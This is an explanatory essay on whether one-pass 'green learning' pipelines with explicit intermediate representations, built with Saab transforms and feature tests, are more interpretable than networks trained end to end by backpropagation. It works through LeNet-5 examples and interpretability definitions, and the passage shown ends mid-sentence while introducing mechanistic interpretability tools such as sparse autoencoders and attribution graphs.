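# Are feedforward learning pipelines with explicit intermediate representations more interpretable than end-to-end trained neural networks?

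## What is being compared, and what "interpretable" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as the digit someone has written. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called weights. The usual way to find the weights is end-to-end training, which adjusts them all together in many small steps to reduce one error measured at the output. A much smaller body of work uses one-pass pipelines, in which the designers compute each stage once from the output of the previous stage and then leave it fixed.

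C.-C. Jay Kuo, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, and his students have developed a family of one-pass pipelines called green learning. They hold that building a model this way makes it interpretable, meaning roughly that people can understand how it gets from the picture to the label. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the exact definition of "interpretable".

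### One digit, two ways of finding the weights

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Kuo uses them at 32 by 32 grey pixels, so each digit is a list of 1,024 numbers. He usually studies LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s for reading characters. Kuo (2016) analyzes it layer by layer in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with A Mathematical Model*.

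LeNet-5 begins with six filters. A filter is a set of weights for a small patch of the input, in this case 5 by 5 pixels, so 25 weights. Multiply each pixel by its weight, add up the products, add a constant $b$, and the result is the filter's response to that patch:

$$y = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_{25}x_{25} + b$$

The response is large when the patch resembles the pattern of the weights. A nonlinear step follows, which in most modern networks replaces negative responses with zero. Each of the six filters fits into the image at 28 by 28 positions, giving 4,704 responses in total. The network halves these grids of responses in each direction and applies sixteen further filters, each of which takes in 150 numbers (5 by 5 positions, six responses at each). After another round of shrinking, 400 numbers represent the image. The remaining layers form the classifier, which turns the 400 numbers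 into ten scores, one per digit.

The intermediate numbers are called representations or features. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that older image processing distinguished the two. A representation re-expressed the whole image in a form from which the image could be recovered, while a feature was something a detector picked out, such as an edge. The distinction is less clear in convolutional networks (those built from sliding filters, like LeNet-5). Green learning restores a version of it. Its filters produce representations, and those that help tell the labels apart become features.

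End-to-end training of LeNet-5 starts from arbitrary weights. The training program runs a batch of digits through the network and computes an error by comparing the ten scores with the correct labels. Working from the last layer to the first, backpropagation then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error. The program adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with the next batch. Because the layers change together, the first-layer filters and the second layer end up suited to each other. *NoProp* (2025), which proposes training without backpropagation, describes this effect as each layer's representation coming to "fit in" with those next to it.

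The one-pass procedure computes its filters once and does not adjust them in response to output errors. It collects the 5-by-5 patches from the training images and derives the first-stage filters from their statistics using the Saab transform, which takes the local average first and then the main directions in which the patches vary. It then computes the filters' responses and derives the second stage from them in the same way. The procedure uses labels only after both stages are complete, first to score each feature by how well a single threshold on it separates the digits, and then to train a classifier that maps the selected features to the ten digits.

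Pipelines in this family usually use the labels only at a late stage, but they do not have to. On an undated page, Kuo's group, the USC Media Communications Lab, describes newer filters that use the labels to align with directions that separate the classes, still without backpropagation.

"Feedforward" has two meanings in this literature. It ordinarily means that data move through a finished model from input to output, with no loops. LeNet-5 is feedforward in that sense, and Kuo's 2016 paper calls convolutional networks a special form of feed-forward network trained with back-propagation. In the title of the 2018 paper, the word describes how the designers find the parameters. That paper keeps the LeNet-5 architecture and replaces only the source of the weights, so its network has the same layers and data flow as a LeNet-5 trained with back-propagation, but only its network has a "feedforward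 design".

The phrase "fixed weights" can also mislead. Backpropagation changes weights only during training, so a trained LeNet-5 applies the same weights to every test image, just as a one-pass pipeline does. Kuo's own papers are clear on this point.

### From explaining networks to replacing them

By its own account, the USC Media Communications Lab began this line of research in 2014 by trying to explain ordinary networks. In a 2016 paper, Kuo argued that a network needs the nonlinear step between layers to avoid a problem he named sign confusion. Without that step, a negative response times a negative weight in the next layer gives a positive number, and so does a positive response times a positive weight, so the second layer's output cannot distinguish a pattern from its photographic negative. Setting negative responses to zero removes the ambiguity.

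He illustrated this on a trained LeNet-5, which correctly classified 98.94% of the test digits but only 37.36% of the same digits with black and white reversed. When he flipped the sign of every weight in the first layer and changed nothing else, the two accuracies swapped. The line of research now directed against end-to-end training began with this kind of after-the-fact explanation of a network trained end to end by backpropagation.

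The next paper, *CNN as Guided Multi-layer RECOS Transform* (2017), was an attempt to give the filter weights a physical meaning. If trained filters do something like matching patches against typical patterns, one could instead compute those patterns directly. In *On Data-Driven Saak Transform* (2017), Kuo and his student Yueru Chen took filters from a variant of principal component analysis, the textbook method for finding the directions in which data vary most. They paired each filter with its negative to deal with sign confusion, which doubled the number of responses. The Saab transform of 2018 avoided the doubling, and the group could use it to set the weights of a whole LeNet-5 without backpropagation.

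The lab conceded that giving up joint optimisation for explainability might reduce performance. In the January 2020 lecture slides *From Feedforward-Designed Convolutional Neural Networks (FF-CNNs) to Successive Subspace Learning (SSL)*, Kuo (2020) listed lower accuracy and vulnerability to deliberately altered images among the design's limits, and concluded that the network architecture had to be abandoned. Its replacement, PixelHop, and the smaller *PixelHop++* (2020) kept the one-pass filters but no longer imitated a neural network. The feature test and a new kind of classifier followed in 2022, the same year that the overview *Green Learning* (Kuo and Madni, 2022) presented low energy use alongside transparency as a reason for the approach.

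*GreenPhase* (2026) applies Saab filters to earthquake recordings to detect when seismic waves arrive. A related method, Forward Projection, also computes its layers in closed form. *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025) claims that one can read the method's hidden units as early predictions of the label.

### "Not latent but explicit and observable"

That phrase is Kuo and Madni's description of the two intermediate results in a green-learning system, the representations and the features. They argue that a neural network's responses keep changing during training, and that where they settle depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training batches and other accidents. So no single value matters much, and people care only about the converged network as a whole. In green learning, they say, the same architecture gives the same weights and responses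 every time, though this holds only if the training data is also the same.

The phrase runs together at least three claims, and they are worth pulling apart.

One is that somebody can read the values out. This is true, and it is equally true of any network whose weights one holds. A few lines of code will print all 4,704 first-layer responses of LeNet-5 to a given digit. Engineers do call the layers in between "hidden", but the name refers to their position. (A company may of course withhold a model's weights. That is a matter of access, and a company could withhold a one-pass pipeline too.)

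A stronger claim is that the values have a formula someone could write down before fitting the model. In a Saab filter bank, the first response is the patch's average brightness times a constant. The next is the patch's position along the direction in which the patches vary most after the average is subtracted. LeNet-5's responses also have a formula of a kind, since they are weighted sums, but the weights are whatever training produces and have no definition in advance. This difference gives the two terms a usable meaning. An explicit representation is an intermediate result whose defining formula precedes the fitting, while a latent representation is a by-product of end-to-end training.

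The third claim is that the values stand for something a person can name, such as average brightness. The fortieth response in the second stage is a weighted sum of weighted sums. Its formula is just as exact as the one for average brightness, but it may not measure anything we have a name for. Kuo and Madni lean towards this third claim when they write that responses at different stages "have different physical meanings". But they describe how each stage gives up detail about position to gain detail about pattern, which doesn't explain what a particular number measures. Much of the dispute over green learning is about whether knowing the formula for a value helps a person name what it measures.

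### What would count as interpretable

Before green learning existed, Zachary Lipton made a similar complaint about the whole field in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He argued that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covers several different properties. He distinguished post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, from transparency, which means understanding how the model itself works. He divided transparency into three kinds.

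The strictest kind of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. LeNet-5 fails this test because its first layer alone needs 117,600 multiplications per digit. A one-pass version with filters of the same size and number needs just as many, so how the weights were obtained makes no difference to simulatability.

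Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, even if the whole model would take a person a long time to work through. For example, a step in a medical decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This is the third sense of "explicit" applied to the whole model. Lipton adds that even a simple model can fail this requirement if its inputs are heavily engineered.

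Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data; Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep networks. One-pass pipelines do well by this standard because principal component analysis and least-squares fitting are among the best-understood methods in statistics. The 2018 design is a partial exception, because it sorts the images of each digit into twelve groups using a clustering method whose result can depend on its starting guess.

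Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. Applied to Kuo and Madni, this advice separates two claims. The claim that we understand how their filters come about is quite defensible, but the claim that we understand what the filters are for needs separate evidence.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, so it depends partly on people. The paper describes three kinds of test. In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the test measures whether the explanation helps them catch errors. A human-grounded test gives lay people simpler exercises, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying what would have to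 change for the output to be different. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as how few features the model uses. The paper considers this last kind most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding.

An argument from the way a model is built, like Kuo and Madni's, belongs with the functional tests and needs the earlier human experiment to back it up. The running example, LeNet-5, reads handwritten and printed characters, which is much the same job as sorting postal codes. Doshi-Velez and Kim list postal code sorting among the systems that need no explanation, because either a wrong result has no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it. Digit recognition is therefore a poor test of whether anyone benefits from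 understanding a pipeline, though it is convenient for showing how one works.

They are good enough, however, to show that the tests can give different results. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, describes two decision trees for classifying digits, both three levels deep. One splits on features a person can name, such as the number of corners. Near the bottom it uses corners to tell 4s from 7s, which makes sense because 4s have more of them. The other splits on raw pixels. It gets half the digits right, much better than the first tree does with the same number of nodes, but it isn't at all clear why it uses those pixels and thresholds. Anyone can simulate either tree with a pencil, but only the first has parts whose role in the decision a person could explain.

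The same thing happens inside green learning. For a long time its final stage was usually a set of boosted trees, a predictor that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention boosted trees as an example of a model class that researchers simply declare interpretable. Kuo's lab disagrees. In *MCL Research on SLMBoost Classifier* (2024), the USC Media Communications Lab concedes that the usual software for boosted trees sacrifices interpretability for performance, and offers a replacement. Both views are reasonable, because a person can follow any one of the trees but not the sum of several hundred. A pipeline that ends in boosted trees can have filters with a clear derivation and still make decisions that no one can retrace by hand.

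In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Cynthia Rudin and her co-authors criticise review papers for often confusing two projects, explaining a black box and designing a model that is interpretable from the start. Green learning belongs to the second project, but so do some networks trained by backpropagation, so there are three approaches to compare. Kuo's group would derive every stage by formula and treat the derivation as the explanation. Other researchers train end to end without restriction and analyse the result afterwards, for example with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's responses as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. The third approach also trains end to end, but under constraints that make the parts readable. For example, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) builds each unit as a logical AND, or AND-NOT, of two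 quantities.

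## How a one-pass pipeline works, and why its designers call it transparent

A green-learning pipeline has three modules, which handle representations, features and the final decision. Nearly every part is textbook statistics, and working a few small cases by hand is the quickest way to see what Kuo's group means by "transparent".

### The Saab transform on four pixels

The Saab transform turns a patch of $N$ pixels into a set of filter responses. Its first filter has $N$ equal weights:

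$$\mathbf{a}_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

The group calls this the DC filter, after "direct current" in circuit theory. Its response is the sum of the pixels divided by $\sqrt{N}$, which equals the average brightness times $\sqrt{N}$.

The program then subtracts the patch's average from every pixel, leaving the AC part (for "alternating current"), and runs principal component analysis on the AC parts of all the training patches. It computes a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixel positions varies together, which is 25 by 25 for 5-by-5 patches. It then extracts the matrix's eigenvectors, which are the directions of greatest variation in descending order. The leading directions become the AC filters, each of length one and at right angles to the others.

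Now take a patch of two rows, each reading 4, 2, so that the left column is brighter than the right. Written as a list it is $(4, 2, 4, 2)$. The DC filter is $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and its response is $\tfrac12 \times 12 = 6$. The average is 3, and subtracting it leaves $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Suppose that the training patches have produced the AC filter $\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$, which compares the left column with the right. Its response is $\tfrac12(1+1+1+1) = 2$. Multiplying each filter by its response and adding the results gives back the patch:

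$$6 \cdot \tfrac12(1,1,1,1) + 2 \cdot \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1) = (3,3,3,3) + (1,-1,1,-1) = (4,2,4,2)$$

Two numbers are enough here because the patch varies in only one way. A different patch, $(4,2,3,3)$, has responses 6 and 1, but reconstructing it from these gives $(3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5)$. Recovering it exactly would take another filter. Four filters could recover any 2-by-2 patch.

Pipelines usually keep fewer filters than that and accept some loss. They typically keep enough to retain a set share of the "energy", the sum of the squared responses. Chen and Kuo (2019), in *PixelHop*, kept 97% of the AC energy for MNIST and 98% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also found that the filters settled quickly on CIFAR-10, where those of the first two stages were close to their final form after about 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, and those of the last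 two after about 2,500.

The transform handles the average separately because, as Kuo and Madni explain, principal component analysis needs data whose mean is zero. It subtracts each patch's own average, which is always available, because the mean of the training set may differ from that of new images.

### The bias, and why it went

"Saab" is short for "subspace approximation via adjusted bias". The bias is a constant that the 2018 version added to every response. Kuo and colleagues built their version of LeNet-5 with a nonlinear step between layers that sets negative responses to zero. To stop this step from destroying information, they made the bias large enough that no response was ever negative.

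The size of the bias follows from a short proof. Every filter has length one, so a response can never be larger in magnitude than the length of the patch itself, $|\mathbf{a}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}| \le \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$. Any bias of at least

$$b \ge \max_{\mathbf{x}} \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert$$

therefore makes every response zero or more. The patch $(4,2,4,2)$ has length $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3, so a bias of 7 will do, and its responses become 13 and 9. Swap the two columns to get $(2,4,2,4)$, and the raw responses are 6 and −2. The nonlinear step on its own would turn that −2 into zero. With the bias added first, the responses are 13 and 5, and the step changes nothing.

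Kuo and colleagues also required every filter in a layer to have the same bias. Adding the same number to all the responses only raises their average, so it changes the DC response at the next layer but doesn't affect the AC filters. Under these two rules, the nonlinear step has no effect, and the filtering in each layer reduces to linear algebra.

*Low-Resolution Face Recognition In Resource-Constrained Environments* (2020) still used the bias. Two years later, Kuo and Madni reported that newer implementations had removed it because the group had changed its mind about sign confusion. They now held that the problem arises only during backpropagation, when a layer's filters and its incoming responses change at the same time. In a one-pass pipeline, a stage's inputs are final before its filters are computed. The newer pipelines also don't set negative responses to zero, so they don't need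 a bias to protect those responses.

This episode is minor but relevant to the argument about transparency, because the designers revised their account of whether the pipeline needed the bias even though it had an exact formula and a proof from the start.

### Pooling, and stages on top of stages

The program pools the responses between stages. For each filter, it divides the grid of responses into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, which shrinks a 28-by-28 grid to 14 by 14. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a search. The four responses in a block come from overlapping 5-by-5 patches that together cover a 6-by-6 window, and the largest indicates how well the filter's pattern matches the best spot in that window. The pooled value will often stay the same when a pen stroke moves by one pixel, but pooling discards the exact position.

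Once the group dropped the bias, responses could be negative again. A later system, IPHop, takes absolute values before max pooling, which Kuo and Madni credit with a small gain. This also discards the sign. The patches $(4,2,4,2)$ and $(2,4,2,4)$ both give 2 on the column filter, so that value no longer shows whether the left or right column is brighter. The bias had guarded against roughly this confusion, although other responses may still separate the two patches.

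The next stage applies the Saab transform again, to neighbourhoods of pooled responses. Each stage covers a wider area of the image, called the receptive field, than the last. For a 32-by-32 image of a digit, with 5-by-5 filters at every stage and pooling after the first two, the sizes are as follows.

| Stage | Grid of responses | Grid after pooling | Pixels behind one response |
|---|---|---|---|
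| 1 | 28 × 28 | 14 × 14 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 10 × 10 | 5 × 5 | 14 × 14 |
| 3 | 1 × 1 | no pooling | 32 × 32 |

It is fair to wonder what the stages achieve, since a series of purely linear steps always collapses into one linear step. Chen and Kuo raise this objection themselves. Their reply is that the input grows from stage to stage, and that it is cheaper to describe a large neighbourhood by combining summaries of small ones. In PixelHop each stage joins a pixel to its eight neighbours, which multiplies the count of numbers by nine. After four stages a single grey pixel would come with 6,561 numbers if the Saab transform did not trim them along the way. (Pooling isn't linear either, so with pooling in between the stages don't collapse.)

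Kuo and Madni also give a qualitative argument for using two stages. A single transform of the whole 32-by-32 image would produce mostly responses that capture fine detail, which varies from one handwritten 7 to the next. With two stages, the first captures local variation and the second global variation, and Kuo and Madni expect more of the responses to have a stable connection with the label.

### One channel at a time

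The first stage can produce up to 25 grids of responses per digit, called channels, one for each filter. PixelHop's second stage transforms all the channels together. With 5-by-5 neighbourhoods and 25 channels, each filter would have 625 weights, and a full set of 625 filters would have 390,625. *PixelHop++* transforms each channel separately, which takes 25 filters of 25 weights per channel, or 15,625 weights in all.

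This shortcut assumes that the channels are nearly uncorrelated. Principal component analysis helps, because it picks directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The paper reports an average correlation between first-stage channels of about 0.016 on CIFAR-10, against 0.53 between neighbouring positions within a channel. On MNIST the figures were 0.33 and 0.48. So the assumption is very good for CIFAR-10's colour photographs and rather rough for MNIST's digits, at least at the first stage. The group's pipeline in *Low-Resolution Face Recognition In Resource-Constrained Environments* is an exception. It transforms the two colour channels of a face image jointly at the first stage, because those two are correlated.

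Treating channels separately turns the pipeline into a tree. The whole image has an energy of 1, and each channel receives a share of its parent's energy. A channel whose share is below a threshold becomes a leaf, while the others pass to the next stage and split again. *E-PixelHop* (2021) calls this the most effective of the group's three transforms, citing its smaller size and better efficiency. It also makes responses easier to trace back to the pixels, because each one comes from a single sequence of filters, whereas a second-stage response in PixelHop mixes all the channels. For example, a third-stage response might come from the fourth filter, then the second filter applied to that channel, then the seventh applied to the result.

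### Scoring features with one threshold

Up to this point the pipeline has used no labels. *Enhancing Edge Intelligence with Highly Discriminant LNT Features* (Wang, Mishra and Kuo, 2023) describes a version for MNIST whose raw features are the 652 channels at the third stage. They are there because they capture variation in the images, which doesn't guarantee that they help tell a 3 from an 8. The feature test checks whether they do.

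Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Supervised Feature Selection from High Dimensional Feature Spaces*, define the test for one feature at a time. The program divides the feature's range into equal segments, usually 16 or 32, and tries each boundary as a threshold. A threshold sends some training samples left ($L$) and the rest right ($R$). For each side the program computes the entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are:

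$$H_L = -\sum_c p_{L,c} \log_2 p_{L,c}$$

Here $p_{L,c}$ is the share of the left-hand samples that belong to class $c$. The program then averages the two sides, weighted by how many samples each holds:

$$H = \frac{N_L H_L + N_R H_R}{N_L + N_R}$$

The feature's score is the lowest $H$ that any threshold achieves, and lower is better.

Suppose there are ten samples, five 3s and five 8s. The best threshold on some feature puts four 3s and one 8 on the left, and one 3 and four 8s on the right. Each side has an entropy of $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$ bits, so the weighted average is also 0.72. The average would be 1 bit for a useless feature, which leaves both sides evenly mixed, and 0 for a perfect one.

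When all ten digits are equally common, their entropy is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. One threshold can remove at most 1 bit, so no feature can score below about 2.32 bits, which corresponds to narrowing ten digits down to five.

When the target is a number rather than a class, Yang and colleagues use the relevant feature test. It works the same way, except that it uses the squared error around each side's average instead of entropy.

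The program sorts the features by score, and the designers keep those before the bend, or "elbow", in the resulting curve. In *DefakeHop++* (2022), a detector of faked face videos, this step reduces 972 features for one facial landmark to 350. Choosing the elbow leaves some room for judgement. Yang and colleagues mark an early and a late elbow, which on MNIST fall at 30 and 100 features out of 400.

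Those 400 features came from a conventional network, a LeNet-5 that Yang and colleagues had trained by backpropagation, so this part of green learning can also be applied to latent representations. With boosted trees as the classifier, the 30 features selected with the test gave better accuracy than the 30 selected with each of three rival methods, but at 100 features all three rivals did slightly better.

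The score is easy to compute and check, but it has a narrow meaning. If the 3s sit in the middle of a feature's range and the 8s at both ends, no single threshold separates them, and the feature scores badly although it is quite informative. Each feature is scored separately, so two features that are useful only in combination both score badly, and a near-copy of a good feature scores about as well as the original. An energy cut-off in the early stages may also discard a useful channel before it can be scored. *DefakeHop++* finds that the discriminating channels are spread over both low and high frequencies, so energy is a poor guide to usefulness.

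### Features made to order

Selection can't help if none of the raw features is much good. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen, since filters fitted without labels may not compete with those that end-to-end training finds. They therefore combine raw features into new ones. Earlier attempts in the group searched for good combinations using random sampling, a particle-swarm method and even stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for end-to-end training, but these searches took a lot of computation. The least-squares normal transform instead uses a formula to calculate the weights for combining the features.

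It begins by dividing the ten digits into two groups, for example 0, 6, 8 and 9 against the rest. Every training sample in the first group gets the target 1 and every other sample gets 0. The program then finds the weighted sum of raw features that comes closest to these targets, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. It does this for every possible grouping at once:

$$A = T X^{\top} (X X^{\top})^{-1}$$

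$X$ holds the raw features with one column per training sample, $T$ holds the 0s and 1s with one row per grouping, and each row of $A$ contains the weights for one new feature. Ten digits split into two non-empty groups in 511 ways. (The paper's own formula gives 511 as well, although the text says 512, which is the count if one includes the split with all ten digits on one side.)

Each generated feature therefore has a somewhat readable definition. The one above is the best linear guess at whether the digit is a 0, 6, 8 or 9. People usually write those digits with a closed loop, so the feature could loosely be called a loop detector. Most of the 511 groupings, such as 0, 3 and 4, have no such description, and even the loop detector may draw on all 652 raw features. The new features scored better than the raw ones on the feature test for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures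 of clothing, as expected, because the method fits them to the same labels that the test uses.

Wang and colleagues also offer a compressed version, which replaces the roughly 511 weight vectors with a smaller number, each of which draws on all the groupings. This saves space and reduces accuracy less than dropping groupings would. But a compressed feature no longer corresponds to any one division of the digits, so it loses its readable definition.

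The pipeline ends in boosted trees. In each tree, a sample goes left or right at a few thresholds and arrives at a leaf that holds a number. Adding these numbers across trees gives a score for each digit. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues use trees with two levels of thresholds and list the setting as 500 trees and 50,000 parameters. The parameter count is consistent with 500 trees for each of the ten digits, or 5,000 trees with ten parameters each. Without the generated features, they needed trees with three levels and 110,000 parameters. The generated features make the trees simpler, but a threshold now applies to a mixture of several hundred raw features instead of one.

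Wang, Wu and Kuo (2026) combine all these parts in *A Green Learning Approach to LDCT Image Restoration*, which removes noise from CT scans taken at a low dose of X-rays. The method works at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 pixels up to 512 by 512. At each one, it uses Saab filters to describe the surroundings of every pixel. It then runs the relevant feature test twice, on 80% of the training data and on the other 20%, and keeps the features that rank high both times. An auxiliary set of boosted trees groups the kept features that occur along the same path through a tree, and the least-squares normal transform combines the features in each group. Another set of boosted trees predicts how to correct the picture carried up from the coarser resolution. The paper concludes that its "explainable feature learning mechanism" offers CT professionals insight into the results. Its experiments compare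 image quality, model size and computation, and plot the scores and rankings from the feature test, but they involve no CT professionals.

### LeNet-5 without backpropagation

The 2018 redesign of LeNet-5 is older than the feature test and the generated features, and it is a cleaner comparison because the network stays the same. Kuo and colleagues compute the first layer's six filters, one DC and five AC, with the Saab transform. The second layer's sixteen filters come from a 150-by-150 covariance matrix. After pooling, each digit is a 5-by-5 grid with sixteen channels. Dropping the DC channel leaves 375 numbers per digit.

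In the original network, three more layers turn the output of the filters into 120 intermediate values, then 84, and finally ten scores. Computing these layers without backpropagation requires a target for each one, but the training data provide targets only for the ten scores.

Kuo and colleagues create the labels by clustering. They divide the training images of each digit into twelve clusters with k-means, which groups similar points around a set of centres. Sevens with a crossbar might end up in one cluster and sevens without it in another. Ten digits with twelve clusters each make 120 pseudo-labels. The target for each training image is 119 zeros and a 1 that marks its cluster. Least-squares regression then finds the weights that map the 375 numbers as closely as possible to these targets. With a constant term for each output, this layer has $376 \times 120 = 45{,}120$ weights. They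 repeat the procedure with 84 pseudo-labels, then use the ten real labels for the last regression. Here too, the network sets negative values to zero after a layer.

Kuo and colleagues say that regressing directly from the 375 numbers to the ten digits performs poorly. A linear formula can't easily fit a single target per digit when people write the same digit in several ways. The pseudo-labels give the 120 values some meaning, since each value estimates membership in one cluster of one digit. But the clusters overlap, so an image of a 7 that looks like a 9 also produces a sizeable value for a cluster of 9s. The finished network was less accurate than the same network trained by backpropagation.

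Chen and Kuo used a softer version in PixelHop. They divide each class into five clusters and spread an image's target over all five clusters of its own class instead of assigning it to one. Closer clusters get more weight, in proportion to $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the image's distance from the cluster's centre and $\alpha$ is 10. Each of the four stages produces 50 values this way, and a standard classifier uses all 200.

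### The designers' case

Kuo and colleagues call their design transparent mainly because of its mathematics. Finding a network's weights by backpropagation is a non-convex optimisation problem, meaning that the error surface may have many valleys, and they consider the problem mathematically intractable for deep networks. Their own design needs only linear algebra and statistics, so they can state which problem each layer's weights solve and why the solution takes the form it does. They can also explain design choices that are otherwise based on experience. For example, they explain pooling as a search for the best match. They call the result "mathematically transparent", and Chen and Kuo use the term "white-box".

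The designers also argue that the pipeline is modular. Under backpropagation, the data and the labels both influence every layer, so it is hard to say where describing the image ends and classifying it begins. In the one-pass design, the filters describe the image and everything after them is used to classify it. An engineer can replace the regression layers with a different classifier without changing the filters, or inspect either half without considering the other.

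The early filters don't use labels, so they don't depend on the task. Kuo and colleagues suggest that one set of filters could be used to recognise objects, track them and estimate depth, whereas end-to-end training would usually need a separate network for each task. A filter derived from pixel statistics alone also can't have learned a shortcut that depends on the labels, such as using a hospital's watermark to predict a diagnosis. The filter may well respond to the watermark, but only the later modules could connect the watermark with the diagnosis.

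However, computing filters without labels makes them harder to interpret, as the paper's own illustration shows. Kuo and colleagues reproduce the nine images that most strongly activate one filter in the fifth layer of AlexNet, a larger network for photographs, and the outlines of cat faces are easy to see. They explain that backpropagation produces such a filter because cat faces recur in images labeled "cat". Their own filters are projections onto principal components, and they describe a target pattern as typically a combination of many responses, so a person cannot name one of these filters as they can the cat-face filter.

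The 2018 paper summarizes its comparison in a ten-row table, which lists interpretability as "Difficult" under backpropagation and "Easy" under the one-pass design. Kuo and colleagues support these ratings with a paragraph arguing that ordinary networks are very challenging to explain fully, while the new design is mathematically transparent. They do not measure interpretability, either by testing people or by using a proxy. They based the robustness ratings, "Low" for both designs, on experiments that attacked each with deliberately altered images. When the least visible of these attacks was aimed at the one-pass network itself, that network's accuracy on MNIST fell to 2%.

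Chen and Kuo published a similar table for PixelHop a year later, again rating interpretability "Easy" for the one-pass method and "Difficult" for deep networks without measuring it. They also rated adversarial attacks "Difficult" to carry out on the one-pass method and "Easy" on deep networks, because they expected principal component analysis to filter out small disturbances. They may have had grounds for this, since the 2018 paper had attributed the weakness to the network architecture, which PixelHop abandons. But they report no attack on PixelHop, and the most similar system the group had tested, a network with the same kind of filters, had failed badly.

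## The case that end-to-end networks can be understood after training

Kuo's group rates networks trained by backpropagation as "Difficult" to interpret. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much larger field, treat this difficulty as a research problem and try to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internals. Most of this work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

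Researchers have a decent answer to Kuo and Madni's complaint about the accidents of training. Once training is over, the network's weights are fixed, and its output depends only on those weights and the input, however training produced them. Anyone with access to the network can read every activation (response), change one, and rerun the network to see the effect. The remaining problem is to find the right units for describing the network, because nobody knows in advance which combinations of activations matter. If a method could find those combinations, name them, and show that changing them changes the output as expected, there would be much less reason to give up end-to-end training.

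### Why a neuron is a poor unit

The neuron, a single number in a layer, is the obvious unit to interpret, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a layer representing more concepts than it has neurons, which is possible if only a few concepts are present at a time.

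A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts. For example, French text might produce the activations $(1, 0)$, legal text $(0, 1)$ and recipes $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first neuron responds to both French text and recipes, so no single label fits it, but the three directions are distinct, and a reader who knows them can tell which concept is present. This only works if the concepts rarely occur together, because a French legal text that combined the French and legal directions with strengths 0.6 and 0.8 would also produce $(0.6, 0.8)$.

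Superposition may not fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Heap and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally, and they are not surprised that neurons in an untrained network are polysemantic too.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ as a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

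$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear step that keeps the entries non-negative and mostly zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. Researchers in this field call each entry of $\mathbf{z}$, together with its direction, a feature. (Green learning uses the word differently.) Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the loss that training minimises:

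$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(\mathbf{z})$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises using many features, and in the classic version it is the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{z}$. For the activations $(0.6, 0.8)$, the dictionary above allows two perfect reconstructions. One uses the recipe feature at strength 1, for a sum of 1. The other uses French at 0.6 and law at 0.8, for a sum of 1.4. The penalty favours the recipe feature, even when the text is a French contract rather than a recipe.

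A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, use 16,384 features and allow 64 to be active at a time.

### From features to circuits

A feature describes what is present in one layer. To explain an output, researchers also need to know how features in different layers affect one another. They call a chain of these effects a circuit, and can draw it as an attribution graph for a single input. The nodes are features, and each edge shows how strongly one feature's activation raises or lowers a later feature's, calculated using a local linear approximation to the network. The graph is a hypothesis about how the network processes that input, and because it relies on an approximation, researchers have to test it by changing a feature and observing the effect on the network.

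Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out many such tests on Anthropic's Claude models. They did not use a sparse autoencoder to find their directions. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions that dispose the model to produce a particular token, either now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. At each layer $\ell$, they average the Jacobian from that layer to the final one over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions $t$ and $t'$ in the text, with $t' \geq t$:

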